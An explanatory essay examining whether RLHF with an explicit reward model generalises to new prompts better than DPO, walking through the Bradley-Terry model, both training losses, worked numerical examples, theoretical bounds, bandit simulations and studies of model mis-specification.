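# Do learned reward models generalise to new prompts better than direct training on preference pairs?

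## How a model is trained from preferences, with and without a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) both train a language model on judgments about which of two responses is better. In RLHF, developers first fit a scoring network, called the reward model, to the judgments, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. In DPO, they train the language model directly on the judgments, without a reward model. Both methods start from the same kind of data and in theory pursue the same objective, but people often claim that RLHF generalises better to prompts outside the labelled data.

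A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. In reinforcement learning, the resulting probability distribution over responses to each prompt is called a policy. A freshly pretrained policy mostly continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model, gives the right name and then continues with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

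Part of that further training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example responses. The examples teach it what to write but not which of two passable answers people would prefer, so the model learns that from preference data. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, points out that comparisons are also often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

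### From preference pairs to scores

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of them labelled as better. In a summarisation dataset that several studies use, the prompt is a Reddit post, the responses are two summaries of it, and a human labeller picks the better one. In UltraFeedback, another common dataset, GPT-4 picked the better response, and some datasets use votes on public comments as labels. The label records which response was better, but not by how much.

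Both methods turn such marks into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from head-to-head comparisons (chess ratings rest on an equivalent formula). It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that a judge prefers response A to response B with probability

p(A ≻ B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

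where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73.1%, and a lead of 3 gives 95.3%.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing, and that constant can vary from prompt to prompt. Preference pairs therefore cannot determine how good a response is in absolute terms, or whether a good answer to one prompt is better than a good answer to another. The formula also assumes that each response has a single score, which is a strong assumption about people because it rules out cycles in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Standard RLHF and DPO both make this assumption, so it cannot by itself explain a difference between them.

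To build an explicit reward model, developers usually take a copy of the fine-tuned language model and attach a small linear layer. The layer reads the network's internal state at the last token of the response and outputs one number. Writing y_w for the winning response and y_l for the losing one, they train the network to minimise, on average over all pairs,

L_RM = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

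The loss on a pair is 0.693 when both responses have the same score, 0.313 when the preferred response scores 1 higher, and 1.313 when it scores 1 lower. Minimising the average loss means choosing the scores that make the observed labels most probable. Lambert notes that practitioners commonly make a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting. The trained reward model can score any response to any prompt, including ones that nobody has compared, but the loss doesn't guarantee that those scores are good.

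### Training a policy against the scores

The second stage of RLHF uses those scores to change the policy. The aim is to find the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over prompts x and over responses y that π itself produces. The reference policy π_ref is the starting model, normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it: it is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The number β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for charging it. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

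Text consists of discrete tokens, so developers cannot simply differentiate the score with respect to the policy's weights. They turn to reinforcement learning instead, and in most of the studies on this question that means PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). One round of PPO goes like this:

1. The current policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores the responses, and the training code subtracts the penalty for distance from the reference policy.
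3. A further network, the value model, estimates what score to expect, so that the update can depend on whether a response did better or worse than that.
4. The update raises the probability of responses that beat the estimate and lowers that of responses that fell short, within limits on how much a single step can change.

The next round starts from the updated policy, which means that the responses change as training goes on.

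A reward model can also improve a model's output without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, used 16 responses per prompt to compare reward models. Rafailov and colleagues used up to 128 on a dialogue task, where the gains levelled off. Generating that many responses for every query takes too much computation for most uses, but the procedure is useful for comparing reward models because it tests them without the complications of PPO.

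### How DPO does without the reward model

DPO rests on the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. For any reward r, the best policy is

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

with Z(x) the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible responses. In words: take the reference policy, multiply the probability of each response by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

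Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log(π / π_ref) − r/β. Adding and subtracting log Z(x) gives KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first is never negative and equals zero only when π equals π_r, so π_r maximises the objective.

Nobody can use the solution directly, because of Z(x). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are roughly 10 to the power of 470 responses of 100 tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. The derivation in Rafailov and colleagues gets around this by reading the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

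r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels:

p(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ(β log(π_r(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_r(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

The probability of a label now depends on two policies and on nothing else. The last step is to put the policy under training, π, in the place of the unknown π_r and to make the observed labels as probable as possible, just as with the reward model:

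L_DPO = −log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

This is the reward-model loss with one substitution. Where the explicit score stood, there is now

r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

which is the implicit reward. It is positive for responses that training has made more likely than they were under the reference policy, and negative for those it has made less likely. Anyone who holds both models can compute it for any prompt and response, labelled or not. A DPO-trained model therefore contains a scoring function too, and researchers can test that function on the same pairs as an explicit reward model.

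In principle, the substitution loses nothing. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability, every reward function has exactly one policy whose implicit reward matches it up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. Whether the two training procedures arrive at the same policy depends on further conditions.

In each training step, DPO raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The step is large where the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly and small where it already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a method without this weighting, the model degenerated on the summarisation task, and one of its summaries mostly repeated the word "when".

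However, the loss depends only on the margin between the two responses, which can widen even when both become less likely. Suppose both start at a probability of 0.010, and the winner falls to 0.008 while the loser falls to 0.001. The margin grows from zero to about 2.1 times β, so the loss goes down. The lost probability must go to other responses, and the pair does not determine which. Lambert describes this pattern, in which both probabilities fall and the loser's falls further, as one of the core issues with DPO, but adds that its exact effect in practice is not well known.

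### A worked example

Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, β is 1, and a reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0.

The closed-form solution gives the optimal policy. A's weight is 0.5 × exp(1) = 1.359 and B's is 0.5 × exp(0) = 0.5. Their sum, Z, is 1.859, and dividing each weight by Z gives probabilities of 0.731 for A and 0.269 for B.

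The implicit rewards from that policy are log(0.731 / 0.5) = 0.380 for A and log(0.269 / 0.5) = −0.620 for B. They differ by exactly 1, the same gap as in the reward model, but each is 0.620 lower than the original score. This difference of 0.620 is log Z, the constant that cancelled in the derivation.

DPO reaches the same policy from the preference labels. Suppose 1,000 people compare A with B and 731 choose A. Training starts at the reference policy, where both implicit rewards are zero and the average loss is 0.693. The loss is lowest when the predicted preference for A matches the observed 73.1%, which requires A's implicit reward to be 1 higher than B's. The policy with that gap again gives A a probability of 0.731 and B a probability of 0.269.

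Changing β changes the optimal policy but leaves the difference in implicit rewards at 1. At β = 0.1, where the penalty for moving away from the reference is small, the optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.99995. At β = 10, it gives A a probability of 0.525.

The two methods agree perfectly here because the example has one prompt, plenty of labels for it, and a policy that can assign any probabilities to the responses. Labels cover only a tiny fraction of the prompts a real model has to answer, so it matters what else each method trains on.

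### Which data each method uses

| Training step | Prompts | Responses | Source of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model (first stage of RLHF) | Labelled | The two in each pair | The labels |
| PPO (second stage of RLHF) | Labelled or new | Fresh ones from the current policy | The reward model |
| DPO | Labelled | The two in each pair | The labels |
| Iterative DPO, after its first round | Labelled or new | Fresh ones from the current policy | A reward model or another judge |

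RLHF does not need more labels than DPO. Ivison and colleagues compared the methods using the same labelled pairs, and PPO's only additional data was the responses its policy generated during training. But RLHF's second stage can also use unlabelled prompts, because the reward model can score a response to any prompt. According to Ivison and colleagues, most earlier work at this stage reused the reward model's training prompts or drew on a general pool of likely user queries. In the original DPO paper, the PPO baseline trained on extra unlabelled Reddit posts that DPO did not use. This difference matters when interpreting that paper's test on news articles.

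DPO as first proposed cannot use an unlabelled prompt, because its loss is computed only from labelled preference pairs. It also trains on responses fixed in advance, which often come from another model. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that wrote the pairs as the reference policy. When that model is unavailable, they first fine-tune a substitute on the preferred responses, to reduce the mismatch between the reference policy and the model that wrote the pairs.

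DPO needs less compute and memory than PPO. PPO typically involves four networks (the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value model), and much of the training time goes to generating text. DPO needs only the policy and the reference policy, and developers can compute the reference probabilities once and store them.

Iterative DPO falls between the two methods. The current policy generates several responses to each prompt, a reward model or another judge scores them, and the best and worst form a new preference pair. DPO then trains the policy on the new pairs, and the cycle repeats with the updated policy. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) tested a version with eight responses per prompt, scored either by an explicit reward model or by the implicit reward of an earlier DPO run.

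### What counts as new, and how to measure success

Lin and colleagues distinguish two changes between training and testing that "generalising" can refer to. Under prompt shift, the test prompts come from a different distribution than the labelled ones. In their example, a reward is trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Under response shift, the prompts are similar, but a different model wrote the responses. To test this, they trained on UltraFeedback, then had versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers to prompts from the same dataset and used GPT-4 as the judge.

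Many tests mix prompt shift with response shift, because a dataset from another source usually has both new prompts and responses from new authors. Response shift also occurs within RLHF, even when the prompts stay the same. As PPO changes the policy, the reward model has to score text that is less and less like the text it was trained on.

Researchers measure a reward differently from a policy, usually by its ranking accuracy, which is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Guessing yields 50%. Ranking accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so it applies to both explicit and implicit rewards. It cannot reach 100% where people disagree about which response is better. In the human study by Rafailov and colleagues, people judging the same pairs of summaries agreed 87% of the time when one summary was plainly worse, but only 65%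 when the two were close in quality.

Researchers usually measure a policy by its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its response to that of a fixed opponent. The judge is usually another language model, which makes the result sensitive to how researchers phrase the question. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO summaries with PPO summaries. DPO's win rate was 47% when they asked GPT-4 only which summary better covered the important points, 54% when they also asked for concision, and 58% with human judges. With the first prompt, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Lin and colleagues used a version of the AlpacaEval benchmark that corrects for length.

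Win rates also depend on the opponent. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, won 5.88% of its comparisons with GPT-4 before Lin and colleagues added their own preference training. The DPO summariser of Rafailov and colleagues won about 61% against summaries written by Reddit users. We can't tell from those two numbers which model is better. Comparing RLHF with DPO by win rate requires the same opponent, prompts and judge. Some studies use no judge and instead test the trained models on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics or programming problems.

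## What the claim says and how its parts differ

The strongest argument for RLHF on new prompts starts from the fact that people can label responses to only a small share of the prompts a model will receive. Judging an answer is easier than writing one, so a reward model can learn general features of good answers from a modest number of labels. It can then score answers to prompts that nobody labelled, and reinforcement learning can train the policy on those scores. DPO uses feedback only on the responses in its fixed set of pairs. On this argument, RLHF should therefore produce a model that does better on prompts without labels.

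This argument contains several separate claims, and authors often cite evidence for one of them in support of another.

### The argument from inverse reinforcement learning

The idea that rewards transfer better than policies is older than language models. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to recover a reward function from observed optimal behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward and looks for a policy. Their setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent takes actions, each action leads to a new state with some probability, and a reward function assigns values to the results. Ng and Russell called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

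Suppose an engineer trains a policy to copy a careful driver on dry roads. The policy learns the driver's braking distance, which is too short on ice. A reward for arriving without hitting anything is just as suitable on ice, and an agent with this reward can work out a new braking distance.

The agent in this example has the right reward and optimises again in the new conditions. A language model may have neither advantage. Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour (a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal). Preference labels narrow the choice, but a reward model is still a network's estimate from limited data, and it can be wrong on an unfamiliar prompt just as the policy can. Developers also usually run PPO before release and then deploy only the policy, so a user's new prompt triggers no further optimisation. Best-of-n sampling is an exception, because the reward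 model scores candidate answers to the user's own prompt.

Another difference is that ice changes what an action does, whereas a new prompt changes only the starting state. Choosing a token always appends that token to the text. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that this makes language a simpler environment than imitation-learning research usually assumes. Whether a learned reward is accurate on a new prompt depends on how well the network extrapolates.

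Even so, Zeng and colleagues apply the older argument to language models, comparing inverse reinforcement learning with behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy an expert. For a language model, behavioural cloning amounts to supervised fine-tuning. One mistake can put the cloned policy in a state that the expert's data never covered, where further mistakes are more likely. They cite Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) for a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a task could quadruple the loss. But they also describe a 2024 analysis by Foster, Block and Misra, in which a cloned policy that exactly minimises its training loss does no worse on long tasks. Real networks don't reach an exact minimum, and Zeng and colleagues know of no study of how much that matters.

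DPO differs from cloning in that it learns from losing responses as well as winning ones and fits a reward of its own. The experiment in the review that comes closest to testing the analogy used SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which treats expert answers as winners and the model's own answers as losers, then applies a DPO-style loss. It compared SPIN with a method that trained an explicit reward model on the same kind of pairs and optimised the policy against it. Both started from a version of Mistral 7B that scored 5.37 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions. After one round, SPIN scored 6.16 and the explicit-reward method 6.33. After a second round, SPIN fell to 3.29 and the explicit-reward method rose to 6.60.

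The first gap is small, and the second looks more like the result of a training run that went wrong than of trouble with unfamiliar prompts. Attributing either gap to generalisation would also require both models' scores on prompts like those they trained on.

### From an open question to a verdict

In the paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues left open how a DPO policy generalises out of distribution compared with learning from an explicit reward. Their only evidence was a test on news articles in which the DPO policy beat the PPO policy, which if anything counts against the claim. They concluded that DPO policies "can generalize similarly" but that the question needed fuller study. They also asked whether a DPO policy could use unlabelled prompts, as PPO does, by labelling its own responses.

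Later reviews are more definite. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), whose current version covers work up to September 2025, rates out-of-distribution generalisation as "Strong" for RLHF and "Weak" for DPO. The only citation for "Strong" is *Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Li, Xu and Yu, 2023), which studies training policies on data outside the preference set. The only citation for "Weak" is the work of Lin and colleagues, which the survey summarises as an average accuracy loss of 3% relative to an explicit reward model across five shifted settings. The two ratings therefore come from studies of different things, although the survey presents them side by side as if on one scale. A 3% loss in ranking accuracy is also little evidence for calling a whole training method weak.

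Xiao and colleagues add in the survey's text that an explicit reward model can learn general preferences, apply them to new datasets and smooth out noisy labels. They also cite Jia's *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (2024) there. Jia's paper is about making reward models generalise, which is a reason to doubt that ordinary ones already do it well. The survey's introduction also lists out-of-distribution generalisation among the known problems of explicit reward modelling.

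The survey again cites Lin and colleagues for DPO's poor performance on unfamiliar prompts, along with *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) by Xu and colleagues. But elsewhere it credits Xu and colleagues with finding a different problem, that DPO can favour unfamiliar responses.

Zeng and colleagues reproduce the example behind that finding. It has one prompt and three possible responses. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third, and the only label prefers the first to the second. The DPO loss is at its lowest when the second response has a probability of zero, however the policy divides the probability between the other two. The policy could give 90% to the third response, which has no preference label. RLHF gives all the probability to the first, because the KL penalty is infinite for any policy that produces a response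 the reference policy never produces.

The example exposes a gap in the DPO loss, but it involves no new prompt. RLHF does better in it because the KL penalty rules out the third response, whatever finite score the reward model gives that response, not because the reward model generalises.

Zeng and colleagues nonetheless attribute RLHF's advantage to the "generalization power" of the explicit reward, which they think helps when the policy's outputs drift away from the labelled responses, and they conclude that reinforcement learning appears to be necessary. Besides the three-response example, they cite a comparison by Xu and colleagues on Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answer in 42% of cases and the DPO model's in 30%, and the rest were ties. This comparison is evidence only about overall quality on one dataset.

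Their most relevant result on unfamiliar prompts is a ranking test on RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs for evaluating reward models. After training on the same preference dataset, an explicit reward model averaged 71% and a DPO implicit reward averaged 51%, which is about what guessing would give. The two scored within a point of each other on difficult chat and on safety, but on reasoning the explicit model scored 69% and the implicit reward 47%. Either this implicit reward learned very little that carried over, or something went wrong in training or scoring it, and we can't tell which from one model.

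### Three claims in one

The sources above support different parts of the argument, and it helps to state the parts separately:

- (A) Ranking: an explicit reward model ranks responses to new prompts more accurately than an implicit reward trained on the same pairs.
- (B) Unlabelled prompts: a reward model can turn prompts without preference labels into useful training signal for a policy.
- (C) Finished policy: after training, an RLHF policy gives better answers than a DPO policy to kinds of prompts that neither the reward model nor the policy trained on.

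Each claim can be true without the others. Suppose an explicit reward model ranks 73% of new pairs correctly and DPO's implicit reward ranks 70% correctly, so the ranking claim is true. PPO may still train the policy to produce odd responses that the explicit model scores too highly. That policy may then perform worse than the DPO policy, even though its reward model ranked new pairs more accurately.

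Now suppose both rewards pick the better of two responses to an unlabelled prompt 70% of the time, which makes the ranking claim false. A random choice would be right only half the time, so the scores still carry information, and an RLHF policy that trains on extra prompts may well beat one that trains without them.

The finished-policy claim could also be true by itself. Suppose developers run PPO only on the labelled prompts, with a reward no more accurate than DPO's. The policy would still train on its own fresh responses, and correcting its own mistakes might make it more reliable on new prompts. That improvement would not depend on how well the reward model generalises to new prompts.

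The claims about unlabelled prompts (B) and the finished policy (C) are the easiest to confuse. A developer might have labels for Reddit posts and a large stock of unlabelled medical questions. If the reward model trains on the Reddit labels, PPO trains the policy on the medical questions, and the policy then does well on held-out medical questions, the result supports (B). Medicine was new to the reward model, but the policy had already trained on thousands of similar questions. A test of (C) would need another kind of question, such as legal ones, that appeared in neither stage. People call both tests "out of distribution", so a reader has to check which stage the prompts were new to.

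### What "static" describes

An explicit reward model and a DPO policy both learn from a static dataset, although comparisons of the two methods often contrast a reward model that generalises with a DPO policy that has only learned its dataset. Xiao and colleagues list reliance on "static parameters" as a weakness of implicit rewards, but this applies equally to the explicit reward model in standard RLHF, because developers freeze it before PPO begins.

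The implicit reward can also score a response to any prompt. The policy and the reward model are both neural networks that use the same weights for every prompt, so training either one on a pair also changes its outputs on other prompts. DPO would change the policy only on the labelled prompts if the policy were a lookup table with a separate entry for each prompt and response, but a reward model in that form would be equally useless on new prompts.

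Rafailov and colleagues observed this in their human study. Judges preferred the DPO model's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, but preferred those of the model before preference training to PPO's only 43% of the time. The Reddit posts came from the test set, so DPO had improved the model's answers to prompts outside its training data, though these were similar to the training prompts.

If a DPO policy labelled its own responses using its implicit reward, further training against that reward would in theory not change the policy, provided β and the reference policy stayed the same. Adding more unlabelled prompts would not help. The policy is already optimal for its implicit reward on every prompt, labelled or not, because substituting r̂ = β log(π / π_ref) into DPO's closed-form solution, π_ref · exp(r̂ / β), gives back π.

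If the developer instead makes the DPO policy the new reference and optimises the same reward again, the optimum becomes proportional to π² / π_ref, which is what halving β would have produced. This strengthens the policy's existing preferences without adding new ones. In the earlier two-response example, the second round raises the probability of response A from 0.731 to 0.881.

This affects how much (B) can help RLHF outperform DPO. Extra prompts may improve an RLHF policy over one trained without them. But if both methods optimise perfectly, RLHF can beat DPO only if its explicit reward contributes something that DPO's implicit reward lacks. Real training is approximate, so practice on the extra prompts might help for other reasons.

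The data that DPO uses in its original form can fairly be called "static", but experiments are needed to show how well what the model learns from that data generalises to new prompts.

### Which studies can test which part

A method can lead on new prompts because it leads on all prompts. If an RLHF policy beats DPO by ten points on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts, it is the better model, but its score hasn't dropped less than DPO's on the unfamiliar ones. A good test of (C) therefore reports scores on both kinds of prompt, and it gives the two methods the same labelled pairs and the same starting model. If only the RLHF policy also trained on extra prompts, the test compares two complete training recipes and can't isolate the effect of the reward model.

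| Kind of study | (A) Ranking | (B) Unlabelled prompts | (C) Finished policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards rank the same pairs on new prompts | Yes | Partly: it shows whether the scores beat guessing | No |
| One reward model trains a policy with and without extra unlabelled prompts | No | Yes | No |
| RLHF and DPO policies, both trained only on the labelled prompts, answer a new kind of prompt | No | No | Yes |
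| An RLHF policy with extra prompts and a DPO policy without them answer prompts like the extra ones | No | Partly: other differences between the methods also affect the result | No |
| The same two policies answer a kind of prompt that neither trained on | No | No | Yes, but only for the complete recipes |
| Both policies answer held-out prompts of the labelled kind | No | No | No, but it supplies the baseline |
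| Theory, or a simulation with a known true reward | Under its assumptions | Under its assumptions | Under its assumptions |
| A survey of which methods developers use | No | No | No: cost and convenience also affect the choice |

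## What theory and simulations show

Nobody knows the true reward for a language model's answers, but theorists can assume one in a proof or simulation. They can then calculate how far a trained policy falls short of the best possible one and find the cause. These settings are much simpler than language. Some have only one prompt, and none of the theorems below covers test prompts of a different kind from the labelled ones.

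### Three sources of error

Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, treat preference training as a contextual bandit problem. A contextual bandit is a one-step decision: a state arrives, the policy chooses an action, and the action earns a reward. Here the state is a prompt and the action is a complete response. The aim is a high average reward over all prompts and over the policy's responses to them, and training can miss it in three ways:

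1. The learned reward differs from the true one, because the labels are limited.
2. Training estimates the average over responses from only a few responses.
3. Training estimates the average over prompts from only a few prompts.

On this account, reward error affects every method. DPO also has response error, which RLHF reduces by generating fresh responses. Training on extra unlabelled prompts reduces prompt error.

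Li and colleagues turn the account into a bound. Let ε_r be the largest error of the learned reward at any prompt and response, ε_s the largest error from using a sample of prompts, and ε_a the largest error from using a sample of responses. Without a KL penalty (β = 0), the shortfall from the best policy is at most

2ε_r + 2ε_s for RLHF, and 2ε_r + 2ε_s + 2ε_a for a method that uses only the responses in the pairs.

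If the three errors are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.03, RLHF comes within 0.14 of the best policy and the direct method within 0.20.

The proof starts with the value of the best policy and replaces the true reward with the learned one, which changes the value by at most ε_r. It then replaces the average over all prompts with the average over the training prompts, which changes the value by at most ε_s. The RLHF policy scores at least as high as the best policy on those prompts under the learned reward, because training chose it to maximise that score. Reversing both substitutions for the RLHF policy changes its value by at most another ε_s + ε_r. The direct method needs one more substitution in each direction, for the sampled responses, and each changes the value by at most ε_a.

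Both bounds are upper limits, so a method with a looser limit may still perform just as well. The second bound also describes an idealised method related to DPO. At β = 0, the DPO loss is 0.693 for every policy, so there is nothing to minimise. At any positive β, a DPO policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward, so its shortfall comes from errors in that reward, not from sampling too few responses. The bound gives both methods the same learned reward, so it doesn't show whether explicit rewards rank responses better than implicit ones.

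Another problem is that ε_s is defined as the largest sampling error over all policies and all reward functions with values between 0 and 1. One such function is 0 on every prompt in the sample and 1 on every other prompt. If new prompts almost never repeat old ones, as in language, this function averages 0 on the sample and nearly 1 overall. ε_s is then nearly 1, the whole range of the reward, however many prompts the developer adds. Li and colleagues call their analysis "quite basic" and suggest looking for tighter bounds.

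The assumption about ε_r matters most for the question of new prompts. Because ε_r is the reward model's largest error on any prompt, a small value already means that the model is accurate on prompts unlike those it trained on, which is what people who doubt that RLHF generalises better dispute.

### The bandit simulations

Li and colleagues also ran simulations, which don't depend on the bound. In the simplest, a prompt is a number s between 0 and 1, and there are four responses. The true reward is a weighted sum of two features, one built from cos(πs) and the other from sin(πs). The fourth response is best when s is below about 0.35, and the first is best above that. The methods learned from 20 preference pairs, and the reward model ranked 60% to 80% of them correctly.

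The simulations compared DPO, RLHF on the labelled prompts, and RLHF on a larger set of unlabelled prompts. In one version of the task, the policy used the same two features as the reward model. In another, the policy's features swapped sine and cosine. A third task replaced the formulas with neural networks. Each prompt was a list of 50 numbers, there were ten responses, a fixed network supplied the true reward, and the methods had 50 preference pairs to learn from.

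The table gives the shortfall from the best policy's average reward, so lower is better. The last two columns split the total improvement over DPO into the part that came with RLHF's new responses and the part that came with new prompts.

| Task | DPO | RLHF | RLHF with extra prompts | Gain with new responses | Gain with new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, shared features | 0.0865 | 0.0688 | 0.0652 | 0.0177 (83%) | 0.0036 (17%) |
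| Linear, mismatched features | 0.4871 | 0.2828 | 0.2685 | 0.2043 (93%) | 0.0143 (7%) |
| Neural networks | 0.4353 | 0.3230 | 0.1967 | 0.1123 (47%) | 0.1263 (53%) |

The linear rows use ten times as many unlabelled prompts as labelled ones, and the neural row uses twice as many. Each figure is an average over ten runs, excluding the best and the worst.

With shared features, the three methods should have ended with the same policy. The reward model's scores and the policy's log-probabilities are weighted sums of the same two features (apart from a constant for each prompt), so DPO fits the same weights as the reward model, divided by β. The policy with those weights is also the exact optimum of the RLHF objective at every prompt, so the choice of prompts doesn't matter. The differences in the first row must therefore come from training that stopped before the optimum, or from some other detail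 of the fitting. Li and colleagues set β to 0.01, so the optimal policy's weights are 100 times the reward model's, and gradient ascent had to move the weights a long way to reach them. This task therefore can't support their claim that extra data helps even when the policy has good features.

The result with mismatched features reflects a real difference between the methods. The reward model could express the true reward, but the policy's features were wrong for the task. DPO had to fit the labels using the policy's features. RLHF first learned the reward using the reward model's features, then optimised the policy as far as its own features allowed. Most of RLHF's gain appeared without any new prompts.

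The neural task gives the best support for training on unlabelled prompts. Fifty labelled prompts leave most of a 50-dimensional space empty, and adding 100 unlabelled prompts cut RLHF's shortfall by 39%. The benefit soon levelled off, with the shortfall falling to 0.1923 with 250 prompts and 0.1855 with 500. A reward model trained on 50 pairs was evidently accurate enough on other prompts for its scores to improve the policy.

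RLHF had an advantage in these simulations that it doesn't have with language models. There were only four or ten possible responses, so Li and colleagues could calculate the average reward over all of them exactly. A language model has too many possible responses for that, so PPO estimates the average from a small sample.

The test prompts also came from the same uniform distribution as the labelled ones. When Li and colleagues plotted the policies from the mismatched task, DPO was close to optimal near the labelled prompts, but RLHF was closer to optimal elsewhere. They call these other regions out of distribution, but they are gaps between 20 random points on a line. To simulate prompt shift, researchers could, for example, label only prompts below 0.5 and test on those above. Even then, the linear reward model would have an unrealistic advantage, because Li and colleagues gave it the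 correct features for the entire line.

### When a model cannot express the right answer

The mismatched task is an instance of a more general pattern. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) analyses this pattern assuming unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, so the methods can differ only because of what their models can express. A reward model is well specified if some setting of its weights gives the true reward, and a policy is well specified if some setting of its weights gives the best policy. Otherwise, the model or policy is mis-specified. Since each can be well specified or mis-specified, there are four combinations.

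| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot express it |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the best policy** | RLHF and DPO both reach the best policy | DPO reaches the best policy, and RLHF can fall short |
| **Policy cannot express the best policy** | RLHF finds the best policy available, and DPO can fall short | Either method can win |

The top-left cell is the textbook case, in which DPO's derivation holds exactly.

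Both cells in which one method has the advantage rest on a single example. A prompt has two good responses with a reward of 1 and a bad one with a reward of 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. Suppose the policy must keep the log-probability of the bad response midway between those of the good ones. It can then make the bad response rare only by giving one good response most of the probability and the other almost none.

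RLHF learns the true reward, so at β = 0.1 it puts almost all the probability on one good response. This earns a reward of nearly 1, minus a KL penalty of about 0.11, compared with 0.67 for the uniform policy. DPO stays at the uniform policy, so one third of its answers remain bad, however large the gap in reward. It stays there because the labels show no preference between the two good responses, and the comparisons with the bad response push the policy equally hard in opposite directions.

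If the reward model is limited instead of the policy, it must score the bad response midway between the two good ones. The best fit to the labels then gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF has nothing to optimise and stays at the uniform policy. DPO's policy is now unrestricted, and training reduces the probability of the bad response to about 0.00002.

When the reward model and the policy are both limited in what they can express, the outcome depends on which is more limited. If the reward model can express exactly the rewards that the policy can express implicitly, RLHF and DPO end up with the same policy, as in the shared-features task of Li and colleagues. Shi and colleagues also construct a case of this kind in which online DPO, which trains on fresh responses from the current policy, beats both RLHF and standard DPO. But their online DPO receives new labels for those responses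 from the true preferences, while RLHF uses a reward model fitted to the old labels.

It is debatable which cell describes a real language model. Developers have often used reward models smaller than the policy, and a small reward model seems more likely to be mis-specified. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Shi and colleagues cite, had a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy. However, the policy has a harder function to represent. A reward model only has to score finished responses, whereas a policy chooses one token at a time, and the right probability for a token depends on how good the responses that begin with it are likely to turn out. The policy therefore has to represent the values of unfinished responses. In the exact solution, each of these values is β times the logarithm of an average of exp(value / β) over the next tokens, weighted by the reference policy,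 and the same formula applies again at each of those tokens.

To test the table, Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, on a safety dataset, with an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened a policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and a reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when the policy was weakened and RLHF used the true reward. Online DPO did better when the reward model was weakened, whether or not the policy was too. The pattern matches the theory, although the researchers replaced PPO with a more stable regression loss and gave the strong-reward version of RLHF the true reward, which no developer has.

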